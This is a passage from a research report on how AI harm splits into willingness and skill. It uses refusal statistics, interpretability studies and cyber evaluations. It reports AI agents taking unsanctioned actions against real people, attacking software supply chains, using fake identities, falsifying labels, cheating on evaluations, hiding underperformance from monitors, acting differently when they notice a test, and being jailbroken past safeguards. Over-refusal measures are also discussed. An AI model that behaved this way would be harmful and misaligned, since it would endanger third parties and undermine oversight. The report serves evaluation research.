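| Gemma-4-12B, benign | 17.7% | 44.5% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful | 84.1% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, benign | 13.2% | 14.4% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, harmful | 15.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, benign | 2.8% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 20.4% |

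In all eight models, more than half of the answers that cited inability to fulfill a harmful request also cited harm. At most 5.2% of answers to these requests gave inability as the only reason, so counting those answers as refusals would barely have changed the results.

On the benign tasks, counting answers that cite only inability as refusals would have changed the refusal rates a great deal. Gemma-4-12B's rate there is about 37% without these answers and 82% with them. An evaluator who included them would conclude that the model is far too cautious, when more than half of the counted refusals only cited a lack of tools. A different system prompt that falsely told the model it had tools cut these answers from 44.5% to 4.9%. Stated inability can therefore depend heavily on what the evaluator tells the model about its situation.

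Refusals without a stated reason are harder to classify. Llama-3.1-70B refused 89% of harmful requests but mentioned harm in only about 18%. If only explicit objections counted, it would look like one of the most compliant models in the study. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the Llama models may depend on whether unexplained refusals are counted.

Judges also disagree about whether an answer is a refusal at all. A second judge, Llama-3.1-8B, regraded 40 answers from each model. It agreed with the first on 95% of the answers from Gemma-4-12B but on only 67.5% of those from Ministral-3-8B, whose answers were more often borderline. When judges disagree on 13 of 40 answers, a ten-point difference between two models is meaningless.

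#### Conversation and tool use

Rodríguez and colleagues then repeated the same requests with tools available to the models. In one condition, the model could see the tools but still had to answer in prose. In another, the instructions told it to use them. In a separate trial, they let agents work over several steps on a larger set of tasks and scored the agents that used the harmful tool.

| Model | Refusals: conversation | Refusals: tools visible, prose answer | Refusals: told to use tools | Refusals: several steps | Average task score after using the harmful tool |
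|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 19.9% | 85.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 33.5% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 65.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 57.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 61.9% | 87.6% |
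| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 69.7% | 84.4% |

Every model refused less when told to use tools, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, even though the models were still instructed to answer in prose. Seven of the eight models refused about 90% or more of the requests in conversation, so they would have looked almost equally safe in a chat test. With tools, their refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 80%.

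If answers that cited only inability had counted as refusals, the missing tools would have inflated the refusal rate in conversation, and part of the drop would have been an artefact. Excluding those answers removes most of that problem. However, a language model judged the answers in conversation, while in the condition with tools the researchers checked whether the tested model called the function that the harmful task needed. That check could count a badly formatted call as a refusal, which would make the true drop larger than the reported one.

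Llama-3.1-8B was the most compliant model when told to use tools, but also the least competent (last column). It met every criterion in 5.9% of the runs in which it used the harmful tool, compared with 59.4% for Gemma-4-31B. If every run that didn't end in a refusal had used the harmful tool, the average harm score in the multi-step trial would have been about 31% for Llama and about 38% for Gemma, even though Gemma refused nearly twice as often.

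### Evidence from inside the models

With all these methods, researchers infer unwillingness or inability from a model's behaviour. If the two depend on different parts of the model, researchers should also be able to change one without changing the other. They would need to separate at least three things: recognising that a request is harmful, refusing it, and producing the harmful content. The first two bear on propensity, and the third is closer to competence.

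#### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the first two in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. At the first point, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model would refuse it. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for accepted requests at the second.

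For each point, the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gave them a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction". Adding either one to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

Since the harmfulness and refusal directions both caused refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also the word a refusing model would tend to produce. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as though the model now took the request to be harmful, while adding the refusal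 direction generally left it at "No". So the refusal direction could make a model decline a request without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful.

Training that made the models accept harmful requests barely changed their internal signal of harmfulness. This suggests that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

The tool-use experiments support the same conclusion. Using a direction learned from conversation, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful from benign requests by the models' activations when tools were present (AUROC 0.76 to 0.91). But when this internal signal was equally strong, the models refused less with tools than in conversation. The tools apparently raised the level of harm needed to trigger a refusal, while the models could still detect the harm.

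However, Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, with a similarity of 76% to 97% of the highest value that measurement noise would allow. Zhao and colleagues had found a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, on a scale where 1 means identical. A probable reason for the difference is that Zhao's team took the two directions from different points in the input, whereas Rodríguez's team took both from the point just before the answer begins. By then the model may have largely turned its assessment of harm into a decision about refusing. The measured similarity may therefore depend on where in the process researchers take the directions.

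#### Producing harmful content

Neither study looked inside the models for the mechanism that produces harmful content. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did so by removing weights from Llama 3.1 8B and from the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. They gave each weight $W$ a score:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

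Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely a given harmful answer is under the model. Setting a weight to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by about $-I(W)$, so a weight with a strongly negative score helps the model produce such answers. The researchers listed the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for harmless tasks, and set the rest of the list to zero. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8B model.

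Harmfulness under attack fell sharply in all three models. StrongREJECT scores fell from 0.15–0.34 to 0.002 or less against one attack prompt combined with translation into other languages. Some attacks still partly worked. The altered Llama model scored 0.24 against a very long attack prompt, down from 0.43.

A lower harmfulness score could just mean more refusals, and the altered models did become more cautious, even about harmless financial questions. A test in which the researchers had also disabled refusal is therefore more informative. Harmfulness still fell sharply, and the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer. They had become less able to write harmful answers, as well as less willing.

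Orgad and colleagues ran several controls:

- Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and in the same parts of the model, did not have this effect. Nor did removing the next weights on the list.
- Performance on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed largely intact. The largest loss was in following instructions.
- Weights chosen using only one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. They hardly overlapped with the weights important for answering trivia questions.
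- When the researchers used the same method to remove factual knowledge, the models got worse at everything in proportion. The method therefore can't isolate just any ability.

They also tested whether the altered models still understood harm. The models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain what was wrong with them. At first the models often refused even to explain, so the researchers had to bypass those refusals to see that the ability remained. Conversely, removing the weights behind refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact.

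Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating propensity from competence, but the researchers did not quite remove competence. Further training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the knowledge was still there. In some cases, though, the retrained models only imitated the form of a harmful answer, without usable content. The separation was also much clearer in models that had gone through safety training than in the versions before it. The weights they removed may therefore support a habit of answering harmful requests that safety training had set apart, more than any skill in chemistry or programming. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers and that they aren't the whole mechanism.

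#### Whether the separation holds in larger models

The largest model in these experiments on internal mechanisms has 70 billion parameters, and most have between 7 and 32 billion. Within that range, size seems to help. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation became easier to separate as models grew, and the dishonesty probes worked better on larger models. Extending the trend to the largest commercial models is still a guess, and Zhao and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

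Larger models may also differ in more than size. Some use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each word. The only such model in the tool-use study, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same drop in refusals, but the analysis of individual neurons that worked on the other seven models did not transfer straightforwardly to it. The study also switched off extended reasoning where possible, whereas many newer models reason at length before they act, which gives recognition, refusal and planning more chances to influence one another. Training also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation after Orgad and colleagues disabled its refusals, although it is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B.

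A further reason for doubt is that these experiments on harmful generation used written answers to direct requests. An agent that breaks into a computer uses the same programming and planning skills as one that repairs it, so there may be no small set of weights that supports only the harmful use. The failed attempt to isolate factual knowledge shows that some abilities are spread too widely to remove cleanly. If a larger model's most dangerous abilities are spread this widely, researchers might still be able to separate its refusals from its skill, but not its harmful skill from its useful skill.

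## How propensity and competence change as models improve

A new model often refuses more harmful requests than the model it replaces, and can do more with the ones it accepts. Whether total harm rises depends on which factor changes by the larger proportion. If refused runs earn no credit, the harm scores of an old model (1) and a new one (2) satisfy

$$\frac{H_2}{H_1} = \frac{1-R_2}{1-R_1} \times \frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

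Suppose refusals rise from 80% of requests to 90%. The new model accepts half as many, so harm falls unless competence at least doubles.

Measured competence on a fixed set of tasks can't rise above 100%. Once a model is close to that limit, measured harm per accepted request can hardly increase, so more refusals will lower the harm score even if the model has learned to do much worse things that the tasks don't cover. A fair comparison between generations therefore needs some tasks that the older model mostly failed.

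For prompt injections and for harm that an agent chooses to cause without being asked, an attempt rate replaces $1-R$. Accidents don't fit the formula, because greater competence should make them rarer.

### Requested harm

Some benchmarks from 2024 partly separated propensity from competence. *RedCode* (2024) gave coding agents 4,050 prompts to run risky code in a closed environment, used scripts to check the results, and counted rejections separately from successful runs. Another 160 prompts asked for malicious programs, and language models and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, judged the code. This second part is closer to a test of competence, and more capable models tended to write more effective malware. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) compared many types of attack and defence. Its main measure, the attack success rate, is a product of both propensity and competence,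 though the benchmark also counted refusals.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the safety of models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, did clearly worse than OpenAI's o3-mini on safety benchmarks and under attack. A "distilled" reasoning model, which learns from a larger model's answers, was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. Models with stronger reasoning also gave unsafe answers that could do more harm. In the distilled models, then, both propensity and competence may have risen. The harm ratings have the same selection problem as $C$, because they cover only the questions that each model answered unsafely.

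The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, measured safeguards and skill separately in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes for one generation to several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary from DSIT, the department that runs AISI. Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

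We can't multiply these two figures to get a change in harm, because hours of an attacker's effort don't measure how often a model refuses. A casual user who gives up after ten minutes probably gets less harmful help than before. But AISI found a way past every system it tested, so a determined attacker still gets through, and then has a model several times more likely to succeed. Harm could therefore fall among casual users and rise among determined ones. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that protection varied widely, so the 40-fold figure doesn't describe every developer's models. The effort needed may not keep rising, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds such general attacks against the best-defended systems.

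Misusers can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so its competence matters most. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Making a closed model refuse more may therefore delay some misuse by only a few months.

#### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

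How much competence improves depends heavily on the task. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security lab Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a small gap on single-step tasks and a large one on long tasks. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives further results from the same lab. The last row of the table below comes from AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The final column, calculated with the formula, shows how far Astra's compliance would have to fall relative to Sol's to cancel the gain in skill.

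| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall in compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks, single tasks | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, single tasks | 85% | 100% | 15% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 54% |
| FrontierCyber challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 60% |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | No successes | 11 of 11 | 100% |

If Sol complied with 10% of requests to run a long attack, Astra would have to comply with fewer than 4.6% to do less harm than Sol. This assumes that neither model refused in Irregular's tests, so the scores measure only competence.

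On Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, only 100% refusal would keep a more capable successor's harm score from rising. A model that can't do a task at all has a harm score of zero however willing it is, so a successor that can do it adds harm the first time it complies. The fall in compliance needed to offset greater competence is therefore largest for the most difficult attacks, which may also be the most damaging.

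AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for this test, so it measured competence alone. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 11 extends down to a success rate of about 72%.

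The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position, and no security team was watching, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Irregular also saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target.

Both Astra versions solved every completed run, so cost, rather than success rate, shows which is more competent. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a misuser with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many tries with GPT-6.2 Astra. Budget also affects the measurement itself, since AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

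Gooding reports that the launch version of Astra refused advanced requests, such as writing code to demonstrate an attack. OpenAI planned to relax some of these restrictions for people defending computer systems. The company can therefore change what the model agrees to do, and for whom, without changing its skill, so a refusal rate measured at launch may soon be out of date.

### Planted instructions

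The limited evidence on how these two models handle prompt injection is more encouraging. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether malicious instructions in outside material could get the agents to steal, destroy data or make unauthorised payments. Gooding reports that, over 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

This is only the product of the two factors. But Astra did better than Sol on most of the skill tests above, so it was probably no worse at carrying out a planted instruction. If it was at least as good, the rate at which it followed such instructions must have fallen by at least two-thirds. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so part of the fall may be due to the software around the model.

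Skill at recognising planted instructions helps the defender, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests on a whole computer. Skill does not help in the same way when the user is the attacker, because the model that best understands a malicious request may also be the best at fulfilling it.

### Harm that nobody requested

In December 2025, Computer Weekly reported that none of the models AISI had tested showed spontaneous harmful behaviour. That changed in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

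AISI gives enough detail to work out a rate for each model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share of runs with an unsanctioned action is close to an attempt rate. The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused. An evaluator who counted only serious harm would have scored all seven models at zero.

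AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant. Completion rates outside a closed test therefore depend on the people being attacked as well as on the model. A more persuasive model with the same attempt rate might have succeeded.

The difference between 21% and 3% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run could make another more likely to go wrong.

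The task may also have led the agents to go out of bounds. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. OpenAI says the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. But AISI found that the errors don't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes went out of bounds when they had everything they needed.

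#### Replaying the decision

Mythos 5's attempt rate of 21% depends on both how often it got into a situation where an attack was an option and how often it then attempted one. A more capable model may get into such situations more often, which would raise its attempt rate even if it were no more likely to attack once there.

Anthropic restarted models from a fixed point in the record of the July run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since every model inherited the same history, the difference in rates can't be explained by how far each would have got by itself. Anthropic counted attacks begun, so skill at finishing them didn't matter either. This is one of the cleaner comparisons of propensity between models, but it covers a single situation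 that Mythos 5 had created, and the other models had to continue work they might never have started.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replications of the July run to test whether Mythos 5 attacked people because it believed they were part of the simulation, which would make the attack a mistake about the facts. The model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

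The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI also edited the model's summary of its progress to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. Simple ignorance can't explain this result, which resembles one from PropensityBench, where models recognised a forbidden tool when asked about it and used it anyway.

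AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. Greater competence may have made the pattern more common, if a model that reasons better is also better at producing excuses. But the comparison doesn't establish that capability was the cause, because Mythos 5 also differed from those models in its training, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

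#### What the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could mean

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt.

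A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5's result comes from a smaller set of tests.

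These are completion rates, so the rise from Sol to Astra could come from more attempts, more skill, or both. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, so it must have attempted one in at least that many. If Sol attempted attacks in as many runs as Astra, it must have failed in at least 78% of them. That failure rate is plausible, since Sol failed on 73% of Irregular's long scenarios.

If Irregular's success rates for long attacks (59% for Astra and 27% for Sol) also applied in AISI's test, Astra would have attempted an attack in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 23%. Skill would then account for a factor of roughly 2.2 in the overall 4.6-fold rise, and attempts for a factor of roughly 2.1. This division is only illustrative, because in AISI's test language models played the people and systems under attack, so success depended partly on how readily those models let an attack work.

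Other evidence suggests that attempts rose. AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than Sol did. Some of these activities, such as posting comments from fake accounts, take little skill.

By contrast, OpenAI says, based on its tests, that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The table lists the published comparisons roughly by how much skill the harmful action takes. The first comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the next two come from OpenAI.

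| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) |
| Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | 73 flags | 34 flags, in 54,218 tasks |
| Completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both models can easily write a false label, so Apollo's test comes close to holding competence constant. Astra wrote false labels far less often in that test, but it did worse on the one measure where the harm takes a lot of skill. A model that chose harm less often than its predecessor but was much better at carrying it out would produce this pattern.

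Differences between the tests could also produce it. AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents in which models had misbehaved, and made the task difficult. A model could behave better than its predecessor in most settings but worse in that one. This would also fit the July results, where harm clustered in a few runs of a hard task.

In an earlier AISI test that Gooding describes, Astra pursued such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. The model was the same, so the 30-fold difference must be in propensity, not competence. That difference is far larger than the gap between most pairs of models, so comparisons between generations are only meaningful if the instructions match.

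Astra's record of asking for permission is also hard to interpret as a single tendency. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra tried to ask in 81% of a subset of runs that AISI selected as likely to go wrong, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its written reasoning addressed what was in scope in every run of that subset. Astra was evidently better than its predecessors at noticing the limit, but noticing it didn't reliably stop Astra from going ahead.

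Progress from one version to the next isn't guaranteed either. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work accurately. Both failures concern propensity, and a capability test would not have revealed them.

#### When better models notice the test

A more capable model may be better at recognising an evaluation, and that alone could lower its measured propensity. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when put in the July situation, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested.

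Apollo found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high level of reasoning effort, and 50.6% at the maximum, included a statement that the model was being evaluated. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction.

A simple model gives an idea of how much awareness could hide. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which happens in a share $w$ of runs, and misbehaves at its true rate $m$ in the rest. The measured rate is then

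$$(1-w)\,m$$

With $w$ at 50.6%, Astra's measured rate of 0.17% for falsified labels would imply a true rate of about 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. For the true rate to be 36%, Astra would have to have recognised the test in more than 99% of runs and not mentioned it in about half of them. Unspoken awareness could be that widespread, but the awareness Apollo observed explains very little of the improvement.

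In AISI's simulations, awareness may instead have increased attacks. Astra often noticed signs that the environment was simulated, and might have attacked because it thought no one could get hurt. If so, 29.2% overestimates how often it would attack real targets. However, the July agents attacked real people while sometimes reasoning that the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

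The number of flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work also depends on what the monitors detect, so if a newer model's misbehaviour is harder to see, part of a fall in flags may be a fall in detection. When testers told Astra to hide deliberate underperformance, monitors that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. There is no sign that Astra was hiding anything in the coding work, and the drop from 73 flags to 34 is too large to be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

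Propensity can also affect measures of competence. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that breaks the rules to reach an answer can look more competent than one that follows them. Unless evaluators check how a model got its result, a rise in scores between generations might reflect a greater readiness to cheat.

### Accidents

A more skilled agent is less likely to cause an accident at each step, such as deleting a customer's complaint by mistake, but the number of accidents can still grow if people give better agents longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes a damaging error in 0.1% of its steps. Over a 100-step task, the chance of at least one such error is about 9.5%. If a newer agent makes half as many errors per step but is given 400-step tasks, the chance per task rises to about 18%, even though the newer agent causes less damage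 for the same amount of work.

It also matters what kind of error remains. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is a tendency towards a particular wrong answer. Variance is how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same task. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the fraction of error that comes from variance. It likens failures caused mostly by bias to misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong objective, and failures caused mostly by variance to industrial accidents.

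Suppose two agents can each respond to a complaint in five ways, only one of which is right. Both choose correctly 40% of the time. When wrong, one always deletes the complaint, while the other chooses each of the four wrong actions equally often. If we score the chosen action as 1 and the others as 0, bias² is the squared distance between an agent's average choice and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual choices and that average.

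| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same mistake | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Makes four different mistakes | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 63% |

Both agents are wrong equally often, but the first is much easier to predict, and a supervisor who guards against deletion would stop all of its errors.

In the paper's experiments, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Model size had no uniform effect, though larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In a synthetic environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew. These results fit the "hot mess" theory the paper is named after, Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 conjecture that more intelligent entities behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal.

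A model can become more incoherent while making less error overall, because incoherence is the fraction of error that comes from variance. If an upgrade cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The results suggest that training removes systematic errors faster than inconsistent ones in some settings, but they don't show that larger models have more accidents.

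It is tempting to treat bias as a measure of propensity and variance as a measure of incompetence, but the match is poor. An agent that always misreads a date format has a bias and no harmful tendency. And a deliberate harm that occurs only sometimes looks like variance. If a run of a given task has just two outcomes, and the harmful one has probability $h$, then bias² is $h^2$, variance is $h(1-h)$, and incoherence is simply

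$$1-h$$

By this measure, Mythos 5's attacks, which occurred in 83% of replays, would be 17% incoherent. Astra pursued an attack in 12% of its runs. If all its runs had been repeats of one task, its attacks would be 88% incoherent, even though it had considered the limits of its task in many of the runs. For rare harms, a high incoherence figure is therefore little help in judging whether the act was an accident.

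The direction of a model's mistakes can help distinguish propensity from a lack of competence. If Mythos 5 had merely been confused about who was real, it should sometimes have mistaken simulated people for real ones. The Indian Express reports that AISI never saw it give a faulty argument that simulated people were real. All its faulty arguments supported continuing the attack, and greater skill alone won't necessarily correct errors that consistently support the same conclusion.

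Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce, at least when an agent can check its work before acting. Averaging $k$ independent attempts at a judgement leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by $k$. If an agent judged five times whether a complaint was closed before deleting the file, the correct judgements would probably outvote a single misreading. The checks have to come before the deletion because another attempt can't restore the file.
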